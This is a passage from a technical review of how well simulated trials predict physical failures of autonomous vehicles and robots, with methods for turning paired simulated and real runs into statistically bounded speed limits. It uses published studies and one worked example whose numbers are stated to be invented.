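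| End-to-end, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

The simulator missed some real failures and predicted others that did not happen. On the harder course in the first room, it missed failures by the modular controller and, in every run, predicted a network failure that did not occur in the physical trial. In the second room it missed real failures by the same network, so an engineer who had concluded from the first room that the simulator underestimated the network would have been badly wrong. The team thinks the simulator missed these failures because its scenery stayed much the same from room to room and did not reproduce the change that disrupted the network in reality.

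The counts are small, so chance could explain some of the differences between simulation and reality. If the modular controller failed equally often in both, a split as uneven as four to none would still occur about one time in 13. For the network's three-to-none split in the second room, the figure is one in 10. For the false alarms on the harder course, it is only about one in 126. The false alarms on that course are therefore well established, but the evidence for each case of false confidence, the more dangerous error, is weaker.

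Simulated and physical trials can also produce the same number of failures when the failures themselves differ. In the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, the modular car failed at a different obstacle and left the lane in a different place than in the physical runs. Mixed reality reproduced the real collisions at the same spot, though the lane departures differed slightly in time and position.

Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row, but it is also the closest to a real test, since only the obstacles are virtual. Those obstacles were still slightly out of place, and with one obstacle, the error in the depth data grew from 3 cm at a distance of 40 cm to 12 cm at 160 cm. Someone also has to take the machine to each location, so the method can't screen thousands of streets in advance.

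### Tracing the failures to perception

To find out why the modular controller failed only in reality, the team bypassed its perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then passed all eight runs on the harder course, as the simulated one did. The Fréchet distance between the real and simulated paths, which is roughly their largest separation when both are followed in order, fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. Nothing else had changed, so the fault was in perception. The real depth sensor detected the obstacles late, while the simulated one gave the planner cleaner data.

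An end-to-end network has no separate planner that could be given true positions, but comparing vehicle-in-the-loop trials with mixed-reality trials serves the same purpose. Both used the real car, and the main difference was whether the network received rendered images or real images with obstacles added. On the harder course, the network failed all five runs with rendered images and did not fail with real ones.

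In the Mcity track runs, Autoware crashed in much the same way as in simulation. The researchers had bypassed its perception there too, and the small-car results suggest that simulated and physical trials agree most easily when perception is bypassed.

### Errors in steering and braking

The simulated car also moved differently from the real one, although this didn't change the pass/fail results on these courses. Given the same commands, it travelled 30% too far in a straight line. It turned left with a radius 45% too small, but its error on right turns was only 14%. The team suspects that the simulator's builders calibrated it on right turns. If so, a check that used only right turns would have missed the larger errors.

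The simulator understated braking distance by 12.2%, or about 2 cm in a real stop of 18 cm. The difference varied by about 6 cm between trials, so that figure is imprecise. In the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, the car stopped about 5 cm too late, a larger error than in pure simulation, even though it was using its own brakes. At its approach speed of 0.43 m/s, the car would cover 5 cm in 0.12 seconds, so a short delay in the rig could be responsible.

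A 2 cm error hardly matters indoors. But if a simulator understated a full-size car's braking distance by the same proportion, a simulated stop of 20 metres would take 22.8 metres in reality, enough to turn a near miss into a collision. Engineers can add a margin for such an error once they have measured it on the vehicle concerned. They can't use a measurement from a small car, because its suspension and weight aren't comparable. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that their simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the disagreement. They still expect similar problems, though of a different size, with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles.

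### Full-size cars on test tracks

Comparisons with full-size cars are older and provide less information about failures. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) formally specified the scenarios and safety requirements. A computer generated test cases from these specifications and ran them in simulation, and the researchers repeated selected cases with a real autonomous vehicle at an industrial test site. They concluded that simulation can identify worthwhile track tests and that testers can systematically measure the gap between simulation and the real world.

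If testers repeat only simulated failures on the track, they learn how many were false alarms but not whether any simulated passes would fail there. On the small car's harder course, the modular controller had no simulated failures, so testers would have had nothing to repeat. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend using vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed reality to replay critical cases found in simulation. That procedure would also miss false passes unless testers replayed some simulated passes.

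A track run is also hard to repeat exactly. Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024), in *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, describe how Volvo Cars dealt with this when it checked its own simulator, as UN Regulation 157 requires of manufacturers that rely on simulation. The team used three scenarios, each with several track runs:

- a stationary car ahead, approached at 70 km/h
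- a cut-in by a car travelling at 20 km/h, with the automated car at 30 km/h
- a cut-out on a bend at 55 km/h, in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary one

A person drove the car up to the start of each run, so no two runs began alike. For each run, the team found the distance to the target when the automated car began to respond, such as when the other car entered its lane. They took the run with the shortest distance, traced it back to a point when the car was still driving steadily, and lined up all the recordings on the distance to the target at that point. Finally, they set the simulated car's starting speed to the average on the track and, for the stationary-car and cut-out scenarios, matched the simulated sensor's range to the distance at which the real car had detected the target.

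They compared the aligned runs with two measures. The first was the correlation between the real and simulated signals. The second was the relative error, where $m_i$ is the real value at each moment and $g_i$ the simulated one:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (m_i-g_i)^2}{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

Most correlations exceeded 0.9. The relative error was below 10% for speed in every run, but between 15% and 37% for forward acceleration and braking. In the worst cut-out run, the error in the distance to the target reached 44%.

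These measures can look acceptable even when the simulation is wrong about whether a run fails. Suppose a real car brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s for an obstacle 45 metres away, and the simulated car brakes at 5 m/s². The simulated car stops after 40 metres, but the real one needs 50 metres and hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. Until the collision, the simulated braking is always 25% stronger than the real braking, so the correlation is perfect and the relative error is 25%, which counts as "fair" on the scale that Fei and colleagues used.

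Adjusting the simulated car's sensor range to match the real car's detection distance makes sense for testing planning and braking, which is what Volvo used the simulator for. But the comparison then can't reveal a failure to see the obstacle in time, which is the kind of failure the simulator missed in the small-car study.

### Rankings that carry over

Engineers often use simulation to choose between designs, which only requires ranking them correctly. Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*, tested this with a one-tenth-scale car in a winding corridor of cardboard walls and a simulated copy of the corridor. They paired each of two route planners with each of three path trackers, the software that steers the car along the planned route. They ran each pair five times in each setting, for a total of 60 runs.

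The path trackers ranked in largely the same order in simulation and on the real car, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.94 for accuracy and smoothness, where 1 means the same order. The choice of route planner had a larger effect on the real car. In simulation, switching planners changed the smoothness of the steering commands by at most 0.030 rad/s², but on the real car, the Hybrid A* planner made them rougher by 0.141 to 0.843 rad/s². The simulated car drove at exactly the commanded speed, whereas the real car exceeded it, and by more with Hybrid A*.

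All 60 runs reached the goal, so the study had no failures to compare, but its data show how simulated and real trials could disagree on whether a design meets a limit. In simulation, the path tracker Vector Pursuit strayed from its planned route by up to 33 cm on average with the Hybrid A* planner and up to 19 cm with NavFn. On the real car, the figures were 19 cm with Hybrid A* and 33 cm with NavFn. Under a 25 cm limit, the Hybrid A* pairing would have failed in simulation but passed on the real car, and the NavFn pairing would have done the opposite. The real runs varied widely, so part of this reversal may be chance. Saeed and colleagues also advise against comparing absolute values between the two settings, because the cars drove at different speeds. That advice is sensible for ranking designs, but checking whether an operating limit carries over from simulation requires comparing absolute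 values.

Rankings from simulation don't always hold in physical trials either. Saeed and colleagues cite work by Kong and colleagues in which the simplest of three path trackers did best on a real scale car, although simulation had ranked them differently. The more complex trackers needed more computing time, and the delay made them perform worse on the road. The path trackers in the cardboard corridor took less than half a millisecond per command, which may be why their ranking stayed the same.

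### Why a close match can give a different verdict

An error in a simulated image changes the verdict of a trial only if it alters what the controller does, and alters it enough to turn a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass. In their 2026 review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may leave the behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the verdict when the car is close to its braking limit.

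The simulated images for the small car scored only about 0.2 against real ones on a common measure of image similarity, where identical images score 1. The network still passed every simulated run on the easier course, in agreement with the physical trials, but it failed every simulated run on the harder course. The poor images mattered only when the driving was difficult. Conversely, two images that look alike to a person can produce different responses inside a neural network.

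Paths are a better guide than images to whether simulated and physical trials will agree on failures, because paths already include the controller's response. In the small-car study, simulated and real paths were within 0.85 metres of each other wherever the failure counts matched and more than 1.3 metres apart wherever they differed. Part of that pattern is circular, because a car that crashes or leaves the lane no longer follows the same path as one that doesn't. The effect of a path error also depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle. An error of 10 cm is harmless with a metre of clearance but can cause a collision with only 5 cm.

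Whether simulated and physical trials agree also depends on which property the testers check. *SimVerity* (2026) examines software agents that operate physical devices, such as a lamp that a door sensor switches on. In the same set of runs, the agents could fail the check for task completion every time but always pass the check for the intended effect, which a single success score would have hidden. Similarly, in the J-turn trials, the real car's heading and sideslip matched the simulation, but its body roll and sideways acceleration did not.

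### What researchers and companies compare

Only 8 of the 235 studies report a pass/fail or disengagement rate, and those 8 don't necessarily pair each simulated result with a physical one. Another measure of safety, such as collisions or time to collision, appears in 34 studies. Sensor and perception measurements are the most common, reported in 107. The review could not establish how many studies trace a simulator error through to a changed pass/fail result.

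Much of the research also aims to improve simulators rather than measure how inaccurate they are. Of the 235 studies, 179 propose a way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and 15 of those offer no substantive test of it. Many others compare simulated data with recordings from real sensors, which is a fair test of a sensor model but does not show whether the simulator can predict how a closed-loop run would end.

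The review covers peer-reviewed work since 2018, and companies may have better data that they don't publish. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. Most described combining simulation, hardware rigs, test tracks and public roads, often returning to simulation after a software change. They judged a simulator by its purpose, since one good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, where shadows, reflections and lighting matter. This fits the results from the small car.

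The practitioners also described problems that make paired trials harder. Some failures occur only occasionally, and testers can't reproduce them under the same conditions. A neural network may behave differently once engineers have compressed it to run on the car's own computer, so the simulated and physical runs may not test quite the same controller. None of the interviewees reported an established method for deciding when scenarios are realistic enough. Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts, so the interviewees' companies may not be typical. The researchers also relied on the interviewees' accounts without inspecting test records.

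### Whether better simulators will close the gap

Tuning a simulator can bring its results much closer to those of physical trials. Saeed and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kadian and colleagues ran nine navigation models on a small robot and in a scanned replica of its laboratory. The correlation between success rates in simulation and reality rose from 0.18 to 0.844 after the researchers adjusted the simulator's settings. New rendering methods that build scenes from real photographs should also reduce the perception errors, though the practitioners said these methods still reproduce materials, reflections and objects that change shape poorly.

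*SimFusion* (2026) compares a fast, simple simulator with a slower, more detailed one and finds that they sometimes disagree on which runs fail. Of the runs that passed in the simple simulator, about 18% failed in the detailed one when the driving system was Autoware, and about 6% when it was FrenetiX. The simulators agreed mainly on passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both. The detailed simulator is presumably right more often, but only physical runs can show that. Two simulators can also agree because both make the same error.

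Sceptics can cite the small car's vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which replaced a simulated part with a real one. This removed almost all of the steering error, but the network still failed all five runs on the harder course because the images were artificial. An improvement helps only if it corrects the error that makes simulated and physical results disagree, and testers often don't know which error that is until a physical run has failed. A simulator tuned in one laboratory may also do no better in another, just as one calibrated on right turns can be wrong on left turns.

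The evidence suggests that better simulators will probably bring simulated and physical trials into agreement on planning and braking failures where engineers have measured the vehicle and the surface. There is much less reason to expect simulators to predict perception failures in an open environment, because engineers would have to model details such as glare or wet leaves before knowing that they mattered.

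### The paired trials that would settle it

A convincing test would use full-size vehicles and several controllers. The developers would freeze the simulator before the physical runs began. The testers would then repeat on the track both runs that had passed in simulation and runs that had failed, several times each, and publish all four counts in the pass/fail table. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks of this kind, with separate results for routine cases and those near the pass/fail boundary.

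To show with 95% confidence that a simulator misses fewer than 10% of real failures, testers need 29 independent real failures, all of which the simulator must reproduce. If the car fails in 2% of routine runs, collecting them takes about 1,450 physical runs. If testers choose conditions in which it fails about half the time, they need only about 58. The smaller set shows whether the simulator correctly places the boundary between conditions where the car passes and conditions where it fails, which an engineer needs to know when choosing a speed or a distance. Only the routine runs show how often a simulated pass would be wrong in ordinary use.

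Some runs should take place at sites that the simulator's developers have never measured. If the simulator predicted failures there as reliably as at the sites used to tune it, engineers could rely on it in similar places without repeating every trial. Outsiders can rarely check such claims now, because 188 of the 235 studies in the review released neither code nor data.

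## How paired simulated and physical trials can set limits on speed, distance and obstacles

If engineers measure a simulator's error for one machine in one place, they can subtract that error from the simulator's results and use what remains to set a limit. They do not first need to know how accurate simulators are in general.

### The procedure

1. Choose the failure and a way to measure it. Clearance is more useful than a pass or fail, because it records how close each run came to trouble.
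2. Freeze the controller and the simulator. Match the surface, slope, load, battery charge and starting speed, and the obstacle's position and movement.
3. Draw conditions at random from the place of use, and run each one both in simulation and on the real machine.
4. Count how often the two verdicts differ, keeping false confidence separate from false alarms.
5. For each pair, subtract the real clearance from the simulated one. The largest difference is the bound on the gap.
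6. Run many more simulations, find the lowest clearance at each speed, and deduct the bound from it.
7. Permit only the combinations of speed and obstacle that still leave the required clearance.
8. Run the real machine at the edge of the permitted region, approaching it from the slow side.

The fifth step comes with a guarantee. If testers draw $N$ pairs at random, the largest gap they find covers at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of all such gaps, with confidence

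$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

This is the failure-free bound for a service record applied to gaps, so 59 random pairs give 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

### A delivery robot at four speeds

In an example with invented numbers, a delivery robot is driving along a pavement when a stationary obstacle comes into view 1.55 metres ahead. The team requires a clearance of 0.30 metres. The simulated robot responds in 0.25 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², so it just meets the requirement at 2.5 m/s.

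The team runs 59 pairs of trials at speeds drawn at random from the four in the table. The obstacle is a foam block that the robot can push aside, because a heavy dummy could stop the robot at zero clearance and hide the size of the error. The team records any overrun as a negative clearance. The robot passes both trials in 52 pairs. In the other seven, all at 2.5 m/s, it passes in simulation and fails on the pavement.

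Those counts rule out 2.5 m/s but are a poor guide to which lower speed to choose. To choose one, the team needs the gap between simulated and physical clearance. The simulator overstated clearance by at most 0.40 metres, a bound that covers 95% of such gaps with 95% confidence.

| Speed | Lowest simulated clearance | After deducting 0.40 m | Leaves 0.30 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.20 m | 0.80 m | Yes |
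| 1.5 m/s | 0.95 m | 0.55 m | Yes |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.65 m | 0.25 m | No |
| 2.5 m/s | 0.30 m | −0.10 m | No |

The limit is therefore 1.5 m/s. Linear interpolation between the second and third rows would give a limit of about 1.9 m/s, but nobody has run the robot at that speed, even in simulation.

The 95% applies to the four speeds combined. If the larger gaps all occurred at one speed, they could make up 20% of the runs at that speed. Before adopting the limit, the team should therefore run another 59 pairs at 1.5 m/s, after some slower runs, and stop if the real clearance falls below the predicted 0.55 metres. The lowest simulated clearance also comes from a sample, so further simulations could produce a lower one. If the sample is 299 random simulations at 1.5 m/s, the team can be 95% confident that at least 99% of all such simulations would have at least that clearance. Together, the two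 bounds then cover at least 94% of encounters, with 90% confidence.

Up to one encounter in 17 could still have less clearance than predicted, and the bound doesn't limit how much less. At 1.5 m/s, the robot would touch something only if the simulator overstated clearance by at least 0.95 metres, more than twice the largest error the team found. But a gap bound covering 99.9% of encounters would require 2,995 pairs of trials.

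### When the gap grows with speed

A team might run all 59 pairs at 1.0 m/s because slow runs are cheaper and safer. If the largest gap were the same 0.40 metres, the gap to expect at higher speeds would depend on its cause. A gap caused by a delay missing from the simulator grows in proportion to speed, while one caused by simulated brakes that are too strong grows with the square of the speed.

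| Speed | Clearance left if the gap is constant | If it grows with speed | If it grows with speed squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.80 m | 0.80 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.55 m | 0.35 m | 0.05 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.25 m | −0.15 m | −0.95 m |

With a braking error, the limit drops to 1.0 m/s. The pairs at 1.0 m/s fit all three columns equally well, so the team needs pairs run at higher speeds to determine which column applies.

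A team with enough data can replace the single number with a function. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, bound the gap separately for each state of the machine and each command:

$$|\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x,u,w)] - f(x,u)| \le \gamma(x,u)$$

Here $f$ is the next state that a simple model predicts from state $x$ and command $u$. The more detailed system's next state is $\hat f$, which also depends on random disturbances $w$. The bars measure the difference between $f$ and the average of $\hat f$. The bound $\gamma$ can be small at low speed and large at high speed, so large errors at high speed don't force a large bound at low speed. The method assumes that the random variation has a known upper bound and that behaviour changes smoothly between the sampled states.

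Ignoring the randomness can lead to collisions. With an earlier controller whose gap function ignored it, a small wheeled robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The study's "real" system was also a simulator, so the method still needs to be tested against a physical machine.

### When the pairs come from the wrong place

Suppose the team ran its pairs on dry paving at the depot, but a tenth of the robot's encounters will happen on wet leaves, where the simulator overstates clearance by 0.70 metres. At 1.5 m/s the real clearance there is only 0.25 metres, which is too little. If the team had drawn its 59 conditions from the actual delivery routes, it would have had a 99.8% chance of including wet leaves at least once. Extra pairs on the depot's dry paving would never have included them.

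Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the sim-to-real gap in how closely a four-legged robot kept to its commanded speed in a laboratory, on grass, on sand and on a stone ramp of about 4 degrees. The gap was smallest in the laboratory, at 0.105 m/s, and largest on the ramp, at 0.127 m/s. Grass and sand gave nearly the same value.

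In its worst simulated run, the robot was 0.014 m/s inside the permitted error. They also subtracted the laboratory gap from this margin, as in the delivery example, and got −0.091 m/s, so the real robot could exceed the permitted error. In its worst laboratory run it did, by 0.045 m/s. The team thinks the motors could no longer reach full speed because the battery was losing charge. A team that always tested with a fresh battery would have missed this.

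Akella and colleagues chose test conditions with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to pick each new test where the worst case might be, instead of drawing conditions at random. This can find a bad case in fewer runs, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about how smoothly results vary between conditions. The guarantee also bounds the average result in the worst condition rather than the worst single run.

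### A faster obstacle

The obstacle in the delivery example stood still, but a person walking towards the robot keeps approaching while it reacts and brakes. With the simulated values, the robot takes 0.45 seconds to react and stop from 1.0 m/s, and 0.55 seconds from 1.5 m/s. The table is based on the assumption that the person stops when the robot does, and it includes the same 0.40 metre deduction for the gap.

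| Robot's speed | Obstacle still | Approaching at 0.5 m/s | At 1.0 m/s | At 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.58 m | 0.35 m | 0.13 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.55 m | 0.28 m | 0.00 m | −0.28 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.25 m | −0.08 m | −0.40 m | −0.73 m |

The robot's permitted speed now falls in steps as obstacles approach faster. It may drive at 1.5 m/s only where obstacles stand still, and at 1.0 m/s where they approach at up to 1.0 m/s. None of the speeds in the table is permitted where a person approaches at an ordinary walking speed of 1.5 m/s. To cover that case, the team would have to test lower robot speeds or fit a sensor that detects people from further away.

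Even these figures are provisional, because the 0.40 metres came from paired trials with a stationary block. If the real robot responds 0.2 seconds later than the simulated one, a person approaching at 1.0 m/s gets another 0.2 metres closer, and the 0.35 metres in the table no longer meets the requirement. The team therefore needs paired trials with moving obstacles.

A mixed-reality testbed can run some of these trials without putting anyone at risk. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2026) describes small physical robots that share a scene with virtual vehicles. As in the vehicle-in-the-loop runs with the small indoor car, the robot physically moves but reacts to simulated sensor data. A virtual obstacle can approach at any speed, and a collision with it damages nothing. But because only simulated sensors can detect the obstacle, these runs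 measure errors in braking and steering, not late detection by the real sensors.

### Bounding the gap one step at a time

The delivery team measured the gap over a whole run, but control engineers often measure it over a single time step and then add it to the simulator as a disturbance. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) does this for small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot, using the same simple model of motion for both.

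Researchers sent each robot to random positions, gave it random commands, and measured the gap between where it went and where the model predicted it would go. For the wheeled robots, they took 600 measurements and could say with 95% confidence that the largest gap was at least as large as 99.5% of all such gaps. For the four-legged robot, 100 measurements gave 97% coverage with the same confidence. They then simulated each controller among randomly placed obstacles, adding a random disturbance no larger than the largest measured gap at every step and using 500 layouts for each check. They tried at least ten controllers per robot before finding one that, with 95% confidence, would succeed in at least 99% of layouts.

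The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 further runs on the physical wheeled robots and all 10 on the physical four-legged one. This is encouraging, since nobody had tuned the controllers on hardware, but it doesn't confirm the 99%. The results are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 7% for the wheeled robots and up to 26% for the four-legged one.

Bounding single steps also has a weakness. If a run lasts 200 steps and each step independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound, about 63% of runs will exceed it at least once. One such step rarely causes a crash, but several in a row might, for instance while a robot crosses a slippery patch. Measuring the gap over whole runs avoids the problem but requires one physical run per data point.

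### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

A team may also want to know how often a machine will fail, or how much clearance it leaves on average. It could estimate this from real runs alone, but simulation can make the estimate more precise. Prediction-powered inference, a method from statistics, adds a correction from the pairs to the average of a large number of simulated runs:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

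The $n$ pairs have real results $Y_i$ and simulated results $f_i$, and the last sum runs over $N$ further simulations. Suppose a machine fails in 9 of 60 real runs (15%) and in 6 of the 60 matching simulated runs (10%). The correction is then 5 percentage points, so if the machine fails in 8% of 1,000 further simulations, its estimated real failure rate is 13%.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulations, the method narrowed the 90% confidence interval for one controller's average score from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with using real trials alone, it reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25% for that controller and over 20% for another. *Beyond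 Binary Success* (2026) applies the same estimate to other manipulation tasks.

Adding simulations helps only up to a point, because the correction still depends on the 60 real runs. In one setting, the simulated and real scores had a correlation of about −0.05, and the simulations gave no benefit. The guarantee also assumes that the paired and unpaired conditions come from the same source. In this experiment, the team took the extra objects from a separate digital library, so this assumption held only approximately.

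Control variates, an older technique, multiply the simulated results by a factor $\beta$, which gives a poor simulator less weight. With the best $\beta$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between real results $F$ and simulated ones, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(F)$$

where $k$ is the number of extra simulations. Real runs alone would give $\mathrm{Var}(F)/n$. Even with unlimited simulation, then, the saving in real runs can't exceed $\rho^2$, which is 81% at a correlation of 0.9 and 25% at 0.5.

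The largest reported reduction in physical trials is for cars. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the average nearest distance to another vehicle at intersections from 138 pairs of real and simulated runs and 781 further simulations. Real driving alone would have needed 807 runs for the same precision. But the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, probably in part because the simulator rebuilt scenes from recorded drives. A team would have no such recordings for streets where its cars have never driven. For a four-legged robot's speed errors, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by about 0.3%.

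Simulation helps less with estimating failure rates than with estimating distances. In the earlier invented table of 1,000 pairs, simulated and real verdicts matched in 97.5% of pairs, but the correlation between simulated and real failures is only about 0.28, so control variates could save at most 8% of the real runs. Prediction-powered inference, which gives the simulator full weight, would make the estimate less precise than using real runs alone. A team should therefore estimate the correlation from a few dozen pairs before running thousands of simulations.

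Badithela and colleagues also warn that control-variate intervals can fall short of their stated confidence level when there are few pairs, because the method estimates the variance from the same small sample. In their tests, adding simulations could make the problem worse. For a safety limit, an interval that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide.

Luo and colleagues stress that both methods estimate averages. Runs with an average clearance of 0.80 metres can still include an occasional collision. A team setting a limit should therefore apply both methods to the share of runs with less than the required clearance, and reserve the bound on the largest gap for choosing the speed.

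Picking the most informative trials can save effort, but it requires adjusting the calculation, because the guarantee for 59 pairs holds only for random draws. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares ways to choose which physical trials to run on a budget of 100, varying the camera angle, table height and object position.

### An off-road vehicle at the edge of rolling over

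The delivery robot is a hypothetical example. For a real vehicle, the closest thing to a full set of data comes from *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Michigan and the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center. It compares two planners that steer a light off-road vehicle over rough ground while a separate program holds its speed constant.

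Both planners predict where the vehicle would go under many steering commands and choose the best command. The baseline treats the ground beneath the vehicle as a flat, tilted surface and prevents rollover by limiting sideways acceleration. The new planner also models roll, pitch and suspension. It calculates how much higher the centre of mass would have to rise before the vehicle tipped over, so it can allow a wheel to leave the ground as long as the vehicle will come back down.

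The team scanned an off-road park in Michigan from a drone and rebuilt it in a simulator. They used three routes: a hill climb followed by a bumpy ridge and a banked turn, the same route in reverse, and a rougher one with a sharper turn. On each route, they simulated the new planner and the baseline at 11 speeds from 5 to 10 m/s and three levels of terrain detail. Each planner ran from 50 random starts in every combination, for a total of 9,900 runs. Wherever the rollover rates clearly differed, the new planner's was lower. It reached the goal cleanly more often than the baseline in 52% of the comparisons, less often in 8%, and equally often in the rest.

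Success did not always fall as speed rose. The researchers suggest that at some higher speeds the bumps shake the wheels more and the body less, which makes the vehicle easier to steer. A speed limit of 8 m/s also permits 7 m/s, which could be worse, so testers have to check speeds below a proposed limit as well as the limit itself.

The 48 physical runs used only the hill-climb route, at 4 to 5.5 m/s, with a safety driver on board.

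| Speed | Runs per planner | Takeovers, baseline | Takeovers, new planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m/s | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5 m/s | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.0 m/s | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5.5 m/s | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the one takeover, the vehicle slid left after the ridge, could not make the banked turn and headed for the trees until the driver braked. One takeover in 24 against none in 24 is no evidence that the planners differ, because a single failure would have to occur with one of them even if they were equally good.

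The recorded paths are more informative because a distance measured in every run revealed a weakness in the baseline that the success counts mostly hid. The baseline repeatedly ran wide after the ridge, even in runs that counted as successes. At 4.5 m/s, the speed with the most runs, the new planner also scored significantly better on a penalty that mainly reflects how long and how deeply the wheels entered the zones around obstacles.

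### What speed limit these data support

The physical runs support further supervised driving with the new planner on that route at up to 5.5 m/s, with the same map, precise satellite positioning and a driver ready to brake. They don't support unsupervised driving, even at that speed. Having no takeovers in 24 runs is compatible with a true takeover rate of up to 12%. For the five runs at 5.5 m/s alone, the rate could be up to 45%. The team also repeated or removed any run in which it judged that the driver had taken over too early, so the counts depend partly on that judgement.

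The simulations do not justify a higher limit either. The simulated and physical speeds overlap only at 5 and 5.5 m/s, and the team did not match individual simulated runs with physical ones, so nobody can calculate the gap between them and subtract it from the simulated results.

The tyre model also used a friction coefficient of 0.6, while the estimated value on site was 0.4. The lower friction reduces the speed at which the vehicle starts to slide on a flat bend by about 18% and makes the shortest stopping distance 50% longer. It can also change how the vehicle fails. The vehicle tips at a sideways acceleration of about 5 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.51, so on flat ground it can roll over before it slides at 0.6 but slides first at 0.4. The simulations mainly compared rollovers, but the one physical failure was a slide.

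The laptop in the vehicle was also slower, updating the plan 8 to 10 times a second compared with 25 times in simulation. At 10 m/s, the real vehicle would travel up to 1.2 metres between plans and the simulated one 0.4 metres. This part of the gap would grow with speed.

To set a limit above 5.5 m/s, the team could rerun the simulations with the real vehicle's friction and update rate, pair them with physical runs, and compare the vehicle's smallest distance to the trees or the edge of the path. If the simulated clearance at 6 m/s was large enough, the next physical runs could be at 6 m/s, and higher speeds could be tested in the same way. Each route would need its own pairs, especially the descent, which the team considered more dangerous than the climb.

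### Three limits from the same pairs

Supporters of calculated limits would use the delivery robot's pairs to correct the inputs to the stopping formula. Suppose the slowest response in the 59 physical runs was 0.30 seconds and the weakest braking was 3.5 m/s². With 1.25 metres in which to stop, the formula gives a limit of about 2.1 m/s, well above the 1.5 m/s obtained by deducting the 0.40-metre gap. The calculated limit is higher because the formula assumes that slow reactions and weak brakes add less distance at lower speeds, whereas the deduction subtracts the full 0.40 metres at every speed.

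The higher figure is right only if those two inputs explain the whole gap. If the robot sometimes detects the block late, the loss doesn't shrink in the same way. The team could check this by comparing the clearance the corrected formula predicts for each physical run with the clearance measured in that run. Until the two match at 2.0 m/s, the lower limit is the better choice.

Those who favour the competent-driver standard would ask how the 0.30 metres was chosen. If they accepted careful mobility-scooter riders as a fair comparison, they could send some round the same course. The robot's speed limit would stay at 1.5 m/s if the riders kept at least 0.50 metres from the block, but would drop to 1.0 m/s if they kept 0.60 metres away. The paired trials would also help an examiner decide whether to trust the simulator for situations too dangerous to stage physically.

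An operator relying on the service record would initially cap the robot's speed at 1.5 m/s, and might start at 1.0 m/s. The operator can then turn each real encounter into a new pair by rebuilding it in the simulator and comparing the clearances. Within weeks, this could produce thousands of pairs from the actual pavements, including ones with wet leaves. All of them would come from speeds the robot was already allowed to drive, so raising the limit to 2.0 m/s would still need separate trials.

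### When to test again

Each limit applies to only one version of the controller, one machine and one kind of place. The table gives rules that follow from the procedure.

| Change | What it voids | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Planning or braking software | Simulated clearances and the gap | All simulations, and new pairs at the limit |
| Perception software, or a sensor that someone has moved | The gap, and possibly the simulated clearances | New pairs, including obstacles that are hard to see; simulations if the sensor model changes |
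| The simulator alone | Simulated clearances and the gap | All simulations, including those in the old pairs; the physical results still stand |
| Tyres, brakes or load | The gap, and possibly the simulated clearances | New pairs, and simulations with the new values |
| New site or season | The gap | New pairs there, starting below the old limit |
| Faster or smaller obstacles | The permitted region | Simulations and pairs with those obstacles |

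When only the simulator has changed, the team can reuse the physical runs, provided that the developers didn't tune the new simulator on them.

If a company tests 20 releases and accepts a 5% risk of error each time, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 64%. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) avoids this by dividing a single 5% risk of error among all future releases. In the simplest version of its schedule, the first test gets half of that risk, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. Under this schedule, the delivery robot would need 72 pairs for the first release, 94 for the second and 151 for the tenth, instead of 59 each time.

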